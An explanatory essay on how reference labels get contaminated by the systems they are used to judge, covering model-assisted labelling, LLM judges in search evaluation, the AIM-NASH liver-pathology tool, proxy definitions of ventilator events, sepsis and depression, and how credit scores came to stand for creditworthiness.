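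At a 90% adoption rate, a majority vote of three moderators is right on about 80% of comments, slightly less than a single moderator at the same adoption rate. With three blind moderators of the same quality, the vote would be right on about 97%. Voting removes errors that people make separately, but here nearly all the errors come from the model, and the occasional moderator who spots one is outvoted.

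### When errors are not independent

The assumption that people and the model make independent errors is the one most likely to fail. Sarcasm, for example, may fool both. With the 80% model and 90% moderators, agreement on blind labels could be as low as 70%, if they are never wrong about the same comment, or as high as 90%, if the model is wrong wherever the moderators are. If both were wrong on the same 8.5% of comments, agreement would be 87% with no adoption, the same as when half the labels were copies. The blind labels are equally accurate in all these cases. High agreement therefore doesn't prove adoption, and an evaluator needs some blind labels from the same people to estimate the amount of adoption.

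Medical records can lead people and models to make the same errors before anyone sees a model's score. *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to evaluating medical AI, points out that a model can appear accurate for a group of patients because it reproduces historical bias in their diagnoses instead of detecting the disease.

Independent errors in the labels instead make a good model look worse than it is. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (Chavoshi, Trivedi et al., 2025) simulates what happens when a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and evaluators use them as the reference standard. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease. The language model labels all 1,000 correctly but also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as diseased. The reference standard then counts 1,900 patients as diseased. A perfect diagnostic model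 flags only the 1,000 who have the disease, so its measured sensitivity is about 53%. The same rate of false positive labels lowers measured sensitivity more when the disease is rarer.

Chavoshi and colleagues found that evaluations against noisy labels tend to underestimate models, but their simulation draws the two sets of errors independently, and they acknowledge that real errors may be linked. In one of their set-ups, 30% of patients have the disease. The labels are correct for 90% of diseased patients and 90% of healthy ones, and the diagnostic model is correct for 80% of each. Under their formula, the model's measured sensitivity is 68% if the errors are independent. If the errors overlap as much as possible, it is 91%, well above the true 80%. Noisy labels from a language model may therefore make an unrelated system look less accurate than it is, and make a system that shares the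 language model's mistakes look more accurate than it is.

The calculation also assumes that people adopt outputs at random, but they reject some bad suggestions more readily than others. Beck and colleagues' reviewers, for example, caught wrong digits far more often than breaches of the task's rules. If people adopt mainly correct outputs, adoption harms the labels less than the formula implies. But people may adopt the kinds of error they rarely notice at a rate far above average, and the score will be least trustworthy for those errors. The formulas also assume that every item gets a label, which is not true where decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

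### Incorporation bias in medicine

Medical researchers encountered this problem in studies of diagnostic tests. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* why doctors had adopted many tests with optimism that later proved worthless. They identified two main faults in the studies. In some, researchers had tried the test on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. In others, they had not kept the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis used to judge it. Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that avoiding these faults might have prevented the early enthusiasm and later disappointment over two tests, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer.

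Incorporation bias is the inflation of a test's measured accuracy when the test forms part of the reference standard used to evaluate it. First10EM's *Incorporation bias* gives the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Researchers evaluate new troponin tests by whether they predict heart attacks, but doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring troponin. Using a different troponin test for the diagnosis reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. The bias is more likely when the final diagnosis depends on a doctor's judgement, because the doctor can take the test into account even if no rule says to. In the same way, a person assigning a label with a model's help can take the model's output into account. Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in medical research, adds that incorporation can sometimes lower measured accuracy, so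 researchers need to work out the direction in each case.

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, by Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, treats incorporation bias and bias from an imperfect gold standard as separate categories. The distinction is also useful for classifiers. Incorporation bias occurs when labellers adopt a model's outputs, and hiding the outputs from them reduces it. Hiding the outputs does not reduce errors that people and the model share for other reasons, which fall under the imperfect gold standard.

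Reporting guidelines now address incorporation by specifying what researchers should disclose, and appraisal tools do so by helping reviewers judge how far to trust a study. The main reporting guideline for diagnostic AI is STARD-AI. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu developed it with 36 co-authors and consulted more than 240 people (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025). Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should state whether the people who established the reference standard had access to the test results. They should also state who annotated the data, what experience the annotators had, and whether they did so during care or afterwards.

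The 2015 version of the guideline already included the question about access, but researchers have often left it unanswered. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies evaluating the performance and operational characteristics of dual point-of-care tests for HIV and syphilis* found it among the poorly reported items. The reviewers also used QUADAS-2, an appraisal tool that covers patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study. If a study did not state that its assessors had interpreted the reference standard without knowing the test results, the reviewers rated the risk of bias from the standard as unclear. That rating is sensible because a reader cannot tell from an accuracy figure alone whether it is inflated.

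These tools were designed for cases where an assessor either saw the test's result or did not. A radiologist who used a classifier for two years and then labelled a test set without seeing its outputs would satisfy the STARD-AI item, but the experiments with the invented disease suggest that some influence could remain. The item also covers only the results of the test under evaluation, and the labels in a public benchmark may have been influenced by a different model.

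*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this sort, built for the Radiological Society of North America. GPT-4o extracted abnormal findings from existing radiology reports, and a smaller language model matched them to 12 labels, such as "lung nodule". Seventeen chest radiologists then looked at the images beside the suggested labels, without the reports, and recorded whether they agreed, with three radiologists reviewing each of 1,000 studies. For 619 studies, the majority did not fully agree with the suggestions, so the radiologists were not approving whatever they saw. All 200 studies in the benchmark come from the other 381, where at least two radiologists accepted the full list of labels.

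Wei and colleagues argue that the method should not compromise accuracy, because three radiologists verify every study. Requiring agreement tends to improve labels. In the earlier example, with 80% and 90% accuracy and no adoption, the labels would be 97% correct if we kept only the 740 comments on which the model and the moderator agreed. But the model would score 100% against those labels, because the filter removes every comment on which the moderator caught its mistake. The unrelated challenger would score 83%.

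The X-ray benchmark leaves out studies where the language models' suggestions failed, so the suggestions match the final labels in every remaining study by construction. It is less clear whether this favours any system in practice. The benchmark tests models that read images, while the suggestions were based on reports written by human radiologists, so even a later version of GPT-4o need not repeat the same errors. It is more certain that the benchmark is missing some hard cases that a test of image-reading should contain. No radiologists labelled the same images without suggestions, so it is unknown how many of the 381 acceptances came from radiologists adopting a suggestion rather than independently agreeing with it.

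### Language models as judges

In many evaluations, a language model now writes the labels by itself. Developers use this model, called a judge, to grade search results, summaries or chatbot answers because it is much faster and cheaper than people. The adoption rate in the formula is then 100%, so the judge scores 100% against the labels, even though they are only as accurate as the judge.

The clearest demonstration comes from research on search engines. Since 1991 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run TREC, an evaluation in which research groups submit ranked lists of documents and people decide which documents are relevant. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) took the 60 best entries from a 2024 TREC task that had labels from both people and Umbrela, a judge based on a language model. They scored every entry with NDCG, a measure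 that reaches 1 when the most relevant documents come first. The two sets of labels put the systems behind the original entries in much the same order, disagreeing about which of two systems was better for about 8% of pairs.

Dietz and colleagues then tested what would happen if every developer built the judge into their system. They reordered each system's documents by Umbrela's grades and scored the new lists with both sets of labels. The reordering improved the systems by the human labels, so a developer would have good reason to do it. But the judge could no longer evaluate them, because its ranking now contradicted the human one on 18% of pairs of systems. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match, fell from 0.84 to 0.63 overall and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by the judge's labels, which would leave almost nothing to improve, but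 between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human labels.

This is an extreme case, since the systems used the same grades as the evaluation. A developer who builds in a similar judge with different instructions would presumably see a smaller effect. Still, one of the original entries did contain a language-model evaluator, and it scored 0.81 when the judge graded it and 0.63 when people did. Dietz and colleagues call the general problem circularity, and say it can arise by accident when a system picks up a judge's preferences through training data or shared design choices.

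In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024), who works on TREC at NIST, makes the broader objection that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, since both involve predicting which documents are relevant. An evaluation treats one set of predictions as true and scores the others against it. A system that reproduces this answer key gets the best possible score, and a system that improves on the key loses points wherever it differs. If a language model writes the key, the evaluation therefore can't show that another system is better than that model.

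Soboroff accepts that the argument applies equally to human labels. When people wrote the answer key, a reported "super-human" score is a measurement error, because a system better than those people would have scored below 100%. A test can show that a model outperforms people only if the people taking it did not also write the answers, just as students do not write the answers to a school exam. Soboroff objects to labels from language models because human performance is a sensible ideal for a search engine to aim at, while last year's model is not.

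Soboroff also predicts that each new model will score worse than the old one that wrote the answer key. This is true when comparing those two models, but a ceiling on scores does not by itself change the ranking of the systems below it. If labels are right with probability L, a system with accuracy c and independent errors scores (1 − L) + (2L − 1)c. Against labels written entirely by an 80% accurate judge, systems with independent errors that are 70%, 85% and 100% accurate would score 62%, 71% and 80%. The scores are too low and too close together, but they are in the right order. The ranking becomes unreliable when systems share the judge's errors. This fits the results from TREC, where the judge ranked the original systems much as people did, but ranked them less accurately once they incorporated its own grades.

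Shared errors may be common even without such copying. Dietz and colleagues cite several experiments in which language models preferred text from their own model family, in some cases where people saw no difference in quality. This is probably because a judge gives higher marks to wording it would be likely to produce itself. Valence, a company that offers AI coaching, found that its judge rated effectiveness higher than people did, and responded by using separate models to write and score the conversations. A different company's model may not be independent, since many models learn from overlapping data. Judges can also share weaknesses with much simpler systems. Soboroff describes research in which language models tended to call an irrelevant passage relevant when it contained words from the search query, a mistake that keyword search also makes.

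Automatic measures can rank systems as people do while often disagreeing with them on individual labels. Dietz and colleagues mention a study of chatbots in which automatic measures put the systems in exactly the same order as people did, although agreement on individual labels ranged from only 0.12 to 0.61. Such a judge may be adequate for choosing among those chatbots, but the result gives little evidence that it would correctly assess a new chatbot that fails in a different way.

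The best argument for using a language model as a judge is that human labellers may be worse. Soboroff reports that researchers working on a major commercial search engine found a language model's judgements more accurate than any outside labeller's. They also found such judgements as useful as crowdworkers' but no better than a trained team's. In a blinded comparison in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026), a language model found a larger share of the errors in radiology reports than senior radiologists did.

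More accurate labels also make differences between systems easier to detect. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time and blind crowdworkers 80%, and two unrelated systems are 80% and 85% accurate. The crowdworkers' labels shrink the five-point gap to three points, while the judge's labels shrink it only to 4.5, so an evaluator using the judge needs fewer items to detect it. The same judge would be a poor choice for comparing either system with the judge itself or a close relative of it. A judge's suitability therefore depends on both its accuracy and what it is judging, and a team needs labels that don't come from the judge to determine either its suitability or its accuracy.

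Those labels are hard to get from blind human grading when the task is complicated. The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* argues that showing people a judge's score anchors them, but that asking them to reduce a long answer to a single number without help tires them and makes their grades inconsistent. It proposes that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain, and that a language model then search the answers for them. But Dietz and colleagues warn that if a language model can predict what the experts will ask for, a system can use the same predictions to write its answers, and the circularity returns even though people wrote the standard.

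## Where have medical definitions moved toward what machines read?

In drug trials for a common liver disease, software can now supply scores that used to come from panels of pathologists. The disease is metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The software, made by PathAI, is called AIM-NASH after the disease's former name, non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified it in February 2025, which means the agency can accept evidence produced with it as scientifically valid. The FDA (2025) followed in December. It was the first AI tool that either agency had qualified for drug development.

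Trials of MASH drugs rely on biopsies, small samples of liver that pathologists grade on a published scale. They score fat from 0 to 3, inflammation inside the liver's lobules from 0 to 3, and ballooning, a swelling of damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2. They also stage scarring, or fibrosis, from F0 (none) to F4 (cirrhosis). Trials mostly recruit patients whose first three scores total at least 4 and whose scarring is at stage F2 or F3. The AI tool AIM-NASH uses the same scale, so the written definitions have not changed, but the grade a given biopsy gets may have.

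### How AIM-NASH learned to score

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI built the tool in two stages. First, 76 pathologists made more than 116,000 annotations on digital slides, marking features such as ballooned cells and scar tissue, and PathAI used these to train neural networks to classify every pixel. Ten liver pathologists then scored whole slides, and PathAI trained further networks to predict their scores from the pattern of classified pixels. PathAI told the agency in its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) that the ten saw only the slides and none of the earlier networks' markings. At this point, the tool was therefore imitating human judgments that its own output had not influenced.

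PathAI's tool approximates the score that the ten pathologists would give without their individual biases. Some pathologists habitually score higher than others, so the networks estimated each person's bias during training, and PathAI left those estimates out when it put the tool into use. The tool's dividing lines between scores may therefore not exactly match any one pathologist's.

PathAI's own staff also influenced the training data. They reviewed a sample of the annotations and removed an outside pathologist's work on a feature if much of it was poor. The EMA asked whether this defeated the purpose of recruiting so many people. PathAI replied that its reviewers had looked for clear mistakes and had accepted the range of views that pathologists hold about ballooning.

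For the main test, PathAI used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials that had supplied no training data. Two expert pathologists scored each slide without the tool, and a third broke ties, to set the reference standard. Eight other pathologists scored slides unaided, and six scored them with the tool's output in view. The experts who set the reference standard had not seen that output, so the test avoided incorporation bias. But they came from PathAI's network of contracted pathologists, and PathAI had chosen them based partly on the results of their earlier work for the company.

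### What a pathologist can change

In a trial, one pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks at the slide and the tool's four scores, and accepts or rejects each score. The FDA describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation", but in the workflow in the European opinion, a pathologist who would have scored a feature one point higher or lower still accepts the tool's score. A difference of two points leads to a rejection and a review by a second pathologist. If the two can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

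One point is a large step on scales this short. Ballooning has only three grades, 0 to 2, so when the tool gives a 1, no pathologist's grade can differ by two points. The pathologist could still reject the slide because the sample was poor or showed another disease, but not because the grade should have been 0 or 2. Yet a fall from 1 to 0 can decide whether a patient's MASH counts as resolved, and a one-stage improvement in scarring can qualify as treatment success. The rule therefore leaves the tool to make many of the distinctions that determine a trial's result.

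Rejections were very rare. Across the four features in the main test, the share of cases where reviewers differed from the tool by two stages ranged from 0.27% for fat to 1.83% for scarring. The EMA describes the number of rejections recorded so far as negligible.

Reviewers differed from the tool by one stage much more often, in 15% to 22% of cases depending on the feature. The opinion does not state what happened to these scores, but the workflow implies that the tool's score was kept. Two other results support this. The tool and the panel gave different scores on 29% to 37% of slides, so the 15% to 22% cannot be the tool's disagreement with the panel. If reviewers had changed so many scores, they probably would not have agreed with one another so closely. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how often pathologists think the tool is right.

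The EMA noticed that the tool performed about as well without a pathologist as with one. It accepted that human review had "face value", but asked for data to justify the review. PathAI answered that a pathologist was a safeguard in case a new drug or staining method caused the tool to make mistakes, and could spot other diseases, which the tool was not trained to find. It also defended the limits on changing scores as necessary for consistency.

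### Agreement with each other and with the panel

The opinion uses a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, to measure agreement. The table shows how well pathologists agreed with one another and with the panel. The figures for pairs of pathologists come from small sets of shared slides, 79 or fewer for the assisted pairs, while the figures for the panel come from more than 1,400 slides.

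| Feature | Pairs, unassisted | Pairs, assisted | Individual with panel, unassisted | Individual with panel, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.96 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Lobular inflammation | −0.05 to 0.47 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.28 to 0.45 | 0.97 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Scarring | 0.09 to 0.74 | 0.91 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Pathologists who used the algorithm to score lobular inflammation gave identical scores every time they read the same slides. Without it, some pairs had agreed no better than chance. But the algorithm's agreement with the panel was only 0.42, and so was that of the pathologists who used it. They agreed perfectly with each other because they had accepted the same scores from the algorithm, many of which differed from the panel's.

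The tool did improve scoring of inflammation and ballooning. Assisted pathologists gave the panel's exact score for inflammation on 63.5% of slides, compared with 54.1% for unassisted ones, and the gain on ballooning was slightly larger. The panel worked without the tool, so these gains can't be explained by both groups copying it. On fat and scarring, agreement with the panel hardly changed, although agreement between pathologists rose sharply. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024) reports the same pattern, describing assisted readings as superior on inflammation and ballooning and "non-inferior" on the other two features. The FDA's announcement makes a weaker claim, that assisted and individual pathologists had similar levels of agreement with expert consensus.

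Individual pathologists are also a fairly easy comparison because, as the EMA pointed out, the tool and one reviewer would replace a panel in trials. PathAI therefore combined the unassisted pathologists' scores into a second panel. This panel's agreement with the first was 0.72 on scarring and 0.74 on fat, while assisted pathologists reached 0.66 and 0.68. The two were nearly level on inflammation, and assisted pathologists did better on ballooning, with 0.56 against 0.52. All the shortfalls were within the margin of 0.1 that PathAI had set in advance, but one was on scarring, the only feature that research cited in the opinion links to patients' long-term outcomes.

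### Who counts as stage F2 or F3

The tool also appears to shift the boundary for trial entry. Pathologists who used it recognised more of the patients whom the panel had placed at F2 or F3 than unassisted pathologists did (by 9.3 percentage points), but excluded fewer of the other patients (by 8.6 points). The EMA and PathAI agreed that the tool places more patients in the F2/F3 group.

Much of the shift is at the mild end of the scale. In PathAI's breakdown by stage, pathologists using the tool scored 170 slides that the panel rated F1, and they rated 45% of them F2 or F3. Pathologists without the tool did so for about 22% of the F1 slides they scored. A patient whose scarring the panel would rate as mild would therefore be more likely to enter a trial that used the tool, and the trial's results would describe a somewhat different group of patients.

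It is unclear why this happens. Only 28% of the slides used to train the scarring score showed mild scarring (F1 or F2), compared with 68% at F3 or F4. PathAI tried to compensate by showing the tool the rarer stages more often during training. The EMA considered it debatable whether the weaker results at particular stages were systematic or due to chance.

### Trials whose results changed

PathAI also submitted results from five finished trials in which the algorithm had rescored the biopsies without any pathologist. The results changed in two of them. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the algorithm's scores showed a statistically significant difference between drug and placebo on the main measure, but the original pathologist's scores had not. In a trial of semaglutide in patients without cirrhosis, only the algorithm's scores showed that higher doses worked better. They also showed smaller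 effects at the lower doses than the pathologists' scores did.

The main conclusions stayed the same in the other three, a semaglutide trial in patients with cirrhosis and two trials of resmetirom, but the size of the effects often changed. In the earlier resmetirom trial, the original pathologist found that 56% of treated patients and 26% of those on placebo improved by at least two points on the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning. With the algorithm's scores, these figures were 41% and 19%, almost the same as a second pathologist's.

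The largest differences were among patients on placebo in the cirrhosis trial. The pathologist recorded an improvement in fat in 33% of them, and the algorithm in 4%. For inflammation, the figures were 38% and 13%. Inconsistent scoring can produce such improvements. PathAI notes that when a patient is on the borderline for entering a trial, pathologists' scores tend to drift towards inclusion. A more neutral score later would look like recovery. An algorithm that applies the same standard both times avoids this. However, an algorithm that was less sensitive to change would also find fewer improvements, and this one found fewer among the treated patients too.

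Results had moved in both directions, which the EMA took as a reassuring sign that the tool did not introduce systematic bias. These mixed shifts make it less likely that the tool simply favours drugs, but they do not establish which scores were right. In the pegbelfermin trial, the algorithm may have detected an effect that noisy human scores had hidden, or the new result may have been a false positive. Deciding between these explanations would take evidence from outside the biopsy, such as whether patients later developed cirrhosis or liver failure.

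### The case for consistency, and for a locked tool

The regulators regard consistent scoring as a benefit in itself. Random scoring errors make the difference between a drug and a placebo harder to detect, so trials need more patients. The EMA expects more consistent scores to give clearer evidence from smaller trials and so bring effective treatments to patients sooner. The FDA hopes to reduce the time and money trials spend on having several experts read each biopsy.

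Pathologists also agreed less about what counts as ballooning than the written scale suggests. PathAI cites a study in which specialists marked about 100 possibly ballooned cells on one slide and agreed unanimously on only one. This weakens the argument that software has displaced a shared concept of ballooning, since specialists may never have had one.

A misplaced boundary is also less harmful in a randomised trial than in ordinary care. If the tool scores scarring slightly too high, it should do so in both the drug and placebo groups, so the comparison between them remains fair. The comparison becomes unfair if the drug changes liver tissue in a way the tool misreads, because those errors affect only one group. Randomisation also doesn't help a doctor who reads biopsies without the tool and later uses the trial to decide which patients to treat.

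The EMA qualified a "locked" version of the tool. PathAI cannot retrain or replace it under the same qualification, because the evidence applies only to the version PathAI tested. A major change may require a new qualification, and companies that used the tool must report even minor changes when they apply for approval of a drug. Locking also keeps scores from the start and end of a trial comparable, and it prevents a feedback loop in which PathAI retrains the tool on its own scores after pathologists have accepted them.

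A locked tool can still give different results when its surroundings change. AIM-NASH gave the same score each time it read the same image, but when three laboratories scanned the same slides with the same model of scanner, its scores matched only 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. The EMA warns that performance may decline as patients and procedures change. PathAI plans to keep comparing some of the tool's scores with those of expert panels. That check requires pathologists who can still score well without AI. Polish endoscopists' detection rates fell after they began using AI, which suggests that such skills may need regular practice.

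### Ventilator-associated events

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed a definition more openly in January 2013, when it replaced hospitals' count of pneumonia in adults on ventilators with a count of "ventilator-associated events". Infection-control staff had identified ventilator-associated pneumonia from a new shadow on a chest X-ray, together with signs such as fever, an abnormal white-cell count and changes in the patient's phlegm. They often disagreed, because fluid or a partly collapsed lung can look like pneumonia on an X-ray.

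The basic event requires at least two days in which a patient is stable or improving on the ventilator, followed by at least two days in which the patient needs more support. More support means that the day's lowest setting rises by at least 20 percentage points for oxygen concentration, or by at least 3 centimetres of water for the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Further levels add signs of infection, new antibiotics and laboratory evidence of possible pneumonia, but no level requires anyone to interpret an X-ray.

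These are fixed rules and involve no learned classifier. The CDC said it made the change partly to get objective criteria that hospitals could apply automatically to electronic records. The new category also contains different patients. Too much fluid in the lungs can count as an event, while a pneumonia that requires little extra ventilator support does not. The CDC acknowledged this by changing the name and advising doctors not to use the criteria to diagnose or treat patients. Because the rules rely on settings that staff choose, a hospital could lower its reported rate by adjusting its ventilators differently, even if its patients were no healthier.

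### Sepsis in electronic records

Sepsis now has one definition for diagnosing patients and another for counting cases in records. From the early 1990s, doctors identified it as an infection with at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast heart rate, fast breathing and an abnormal white-cell count. In 2016, an international group replaced this with Sepsis-3, which defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection. Doctors measure the dysfunction with a score that covers six organ systems.

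Sepsis-3 redefined sepsis mainly for medical reasons. Many people with minor infections had the signs used in the older definition, and some gravely ill patients did not. Ease of detection played a smaller part, because researchers tested possible criteria on large sets of electronic records, which favoured measurements that hospitals already recorded.

The CDC designed its Adult Sepsis Event, published in 2018, from the start to be detectable in medical records. The definition generally requires a blood culture, at least four days of new antibiotics and a sign of organ failure, such as a sharp rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. The CDC chose fixed rules so that hospitals everywhere could compute the count in the same way, and so that the count would not rise merely because hospitals had begun to record more sepsis in their billing codes.

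Two of the criteria record what doctors did rather than the patient's condition. If nobody suspects sepsis, a patient who has it may never get a blood culture and so never be counted. An alert that leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. A sepsis classifier in routine use can therefore influence the standard used to test it.

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a learned classifier supplied by the records company Epic. Doctors changed the definition of sepsis, but the classifier did not change with it. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that developers trained and evaluated models such as Epic's on the signs used in the older definition, and that models trained this way perform erratically against the newer one, Sepsis-3.

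University of Michigan researchers reported in 2021 that Epic's model had missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at their hospital. They counted patients as having sepsis if they met either the CDC's criteria or a combination of billing codes and clinical signs, so differences in definition may explain some of the misses. Fosset and colleagues attribute the model's decline to changes in medical practice, coding and patients. They add that a clinical trial under way during a change like the one in 2016 would be very hard to interpret, because usual care and the meaning of the outcome would both change partway through.

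### Heart traces and chest X-rays labelled by software

Researchers who need hundreds of thousands of labelled examples often take the labels from older software. Machines that record electrocardiograms, or heart traces, have printed suggested diagnoses for decades, mostly by applying fixed rules to measurements of the trace. MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public collection of about 800,000 traces from a Boston hospital, includes these automatic statements. If a team trains a neural network on some of these statements and tests it on others, a high score means the network has learned to imitate the older program.

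The developers of a Brazilian model published in 2020 reduced this risk. They labelled more than two million traces by combining the output of older programs with doctors' written reports, then tested the model on 827 traces that cardiologists had labelled separately. The older software therefore affected what the model learned, but had much less effect on how the developers evaluated it.

Software usually labels chest X-rays from the radiologist's report instead of the image. The US National Institutes of Health released more than 112,000 labelled X-rays in 2017, and Stanford University released CheXpert, with more than 224,000, in 2019. For both, programs searched radiologists' reports for findings such as pneumonia and tried to recognise phrases that ruled them out. CheXpert's program used fixed rules. A Stanford team later trained a language model, CheXbert, to do the same job, first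 on the rules' output and then on radiologists' labels.

A label such as "enlarged heart" originally meant that a radiologist had seen one. In these datasets, it means that a program found one in the radiologist's report. The two can differ even if the program reads every report correctly, because radiologists don't always mention a condition that their colleagues may already know about. Cost drove the change as much as detectability did, since paying radiologists to label every image again would have been very expensive. Hospitals still diagnose pneumonia as they did before, but for a classifier that researchers train and test only on these labels, the program's reading of the report is the working definition. For CheXpert's final test, radiologists avoided this problem by labeling 500 studies from the images themselves.

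### Whose diagnosis of depression?

No blood test or scan can settle a diagnosis of depression, so the label depends on whether researchers use patients' answers to a symptom questionnaire or the diagnosis codes clinicians enter in the record. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) compared the two in the records of 644,387 US adults between 2012 and 2019. The questionnaire was the PHQ-9, which has nine questions and is scored from 0 to 27.

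Patients' scores often didn't match the diagnoses in their records. About 43% of patients scored at least 10, the usual threshold for further attention, but only 19% had a recorded diagnosis of depression. Even among those who scored 26 or 27, which requires reporting almost every symptom nearly every day, clinicians had recorded depression for only 44.5%.

Tonge and Adams then trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, to predict depression from the rest of the record. They trained one tree on clinicians' codes, another on scores of 26 or 27, and a third on cases where both sources indicated depression. The trees performed almost equally well on new patients, with an AUC of 0.62 or 0.63, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

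However, the trees differed in their most influential predictors. For clinicians' codes, these were an anxiety diagnosis, being recorded as white, being unmarried, smoking and being female. For patients' own reports, they were younger age, an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried and two measures of blood pressure. Race may have mattered for the codes because clinicians diagnose some groups more readily than others. Tonge and Adams cite research in which clinicians diagnosed mental health problems less often in Black patients than in white patients, and differences in how common those problems are did not fully explain the gap. A classifier trained on the codes could learn that pattern.

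The questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. Physical illness can cause some of the symptoms it asks about, such as tiredness and poor sleep, which is why Tonge and Adams set such a high threshold. That threshold affected the results. The tree trained on scores of 26 or 27 caught 28% of the patients it was meant to find, while the tree trained on clinicians' codes caught 33% of its own target group. When Tonge and Adams lowered the questionnaire threshold to 20, the 28% rose to 49%.

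Tonge and Adams cite a review in which only one of 19 studies that used machine learning to identify depression from health records relied on patients' own reports. Convenience probably had an effect on research similar to redefining depression, though nobody redefined it to suit these classifiers. Diagnosis codes and prescriptions are already in the record in computer-readable form, while questionnaires are often missing.

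## How did the credit score come to stand for creditworthiness?

Creditworthiness, like depression, cannot be observed directly. Lenders do eventually learn whether a borrower repays on time, while clinicians may never get a comparable check on a diagnosis. US mortgage lenders nevertheless came to treat a score that predicts repayment as though it were creditworthiness itself, and regulators and investors wrote that score into their rules.

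### From character to a number

Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, traces the change through the FICO score. Lenders had traditionally thought of creditworthiness as a personal quality, close to good character, and credit managers behaved as though applicants either deserved a loan or did not. The firm Fair Isaac offered a statistical alternative, introducing the first credit score in 1958 and the FICO score in 1989 (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024, *Credit Scores*). The FICO score runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by how likely they are to default, using credit bureaus' repayment records but not income or occupation.

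Mortgage lenders adopted the score later, mainly because of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two government-sponsored companies buy mortgages and package them into securities for investors, so they depend on the judgement of thousands of lenders. They used to control quality with thick rulebooks that sorted loans into grades from A to D, but lenders read the rules differently, and one lender's A- could look much like another's B. Mortgage brokers, who earned commission on completed loans, also assembled the credit reports and could "cleanse" them. Freddie Mac wanted a summary of each applicant's record that brokers could not alter, and it adopted the score largely to make assessments more reliable.

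In a July 1995 letter, which Bubb and Kaufman quote in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Freddie Mac told its lenders to give applicants with credit scores above 660 a "basic" review, those between 620 and 660 a "comprehensive" one, and those below 620 a "particularly detailed" one. Unless there were extenuating circumstances, lenders were to treat a score below 620 as a strong sign that the borrower "does not show sufficient willingness to repay as agreed".

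The word "willingness" comes from an older way of describing borrowers by their character. A score estimates how often people with similar records default, and some people who default were willing to pay but lost a job or fell ill. Poon found a similar substitution in a 1996 report for a US Senate committee, in which Freddie Mac explicitly equated FICO scores with creditworthiness. This made statistical lending easier to explain to legislators, but it also made a ranking sound like a personal trait, even though the ranking changes with a person's recent borrowing.

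Freddie Mac had evidence for its cutoffs. In its own studies, borrowers with scores below 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660. A loan officer's opinion of someone's character was rarely backed by such data, and it left more room for prejudice. US law bars credit scores from using race or sex.

### Rules written in terms of the score

Fannie Mae adopted the score within months, reportedly because lenders had begun sending it the loans that Freddie Mac turned down. The rating agency Standard & Poor's then spread the score to the rest of the market. It tested other companies' underwriting software against FICO scores and made it easier to get a rating for loans that had them. In 1998, only half of prime mortgages and 30% of non-prime ones had a score in their underwriting data, but by 2003 nearly all did.

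"Subprime" also came to be defined by a score. A subprime loan had been one that did not meet the rulebook's requirements. Now a prime lender could describe itself as one that served people with scores of 660 or more, and anyone who lent to people with lower scores became a subprime lender. Lenders had mostly turned such applicants away, but Poon argues that the graded scale let them offer each band of scores a loan at a different price.

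Regulators used the line too. The Federal Reserve's *Subprime Lending* (2001) contains joint guidance from four US agencies that lists features that may identify a subprime borrower, including recent missed payments, a bankruptcy in the past five years and "a credit bureau risk score (FICO) of 660 or below". As a starting point, examiners would expect a bank with a large subprime programme to hold one and a half to three times as much capital against those loans as against similar loans that are not subprime. Bhide (2017) argues more generally that US rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on credit scores.

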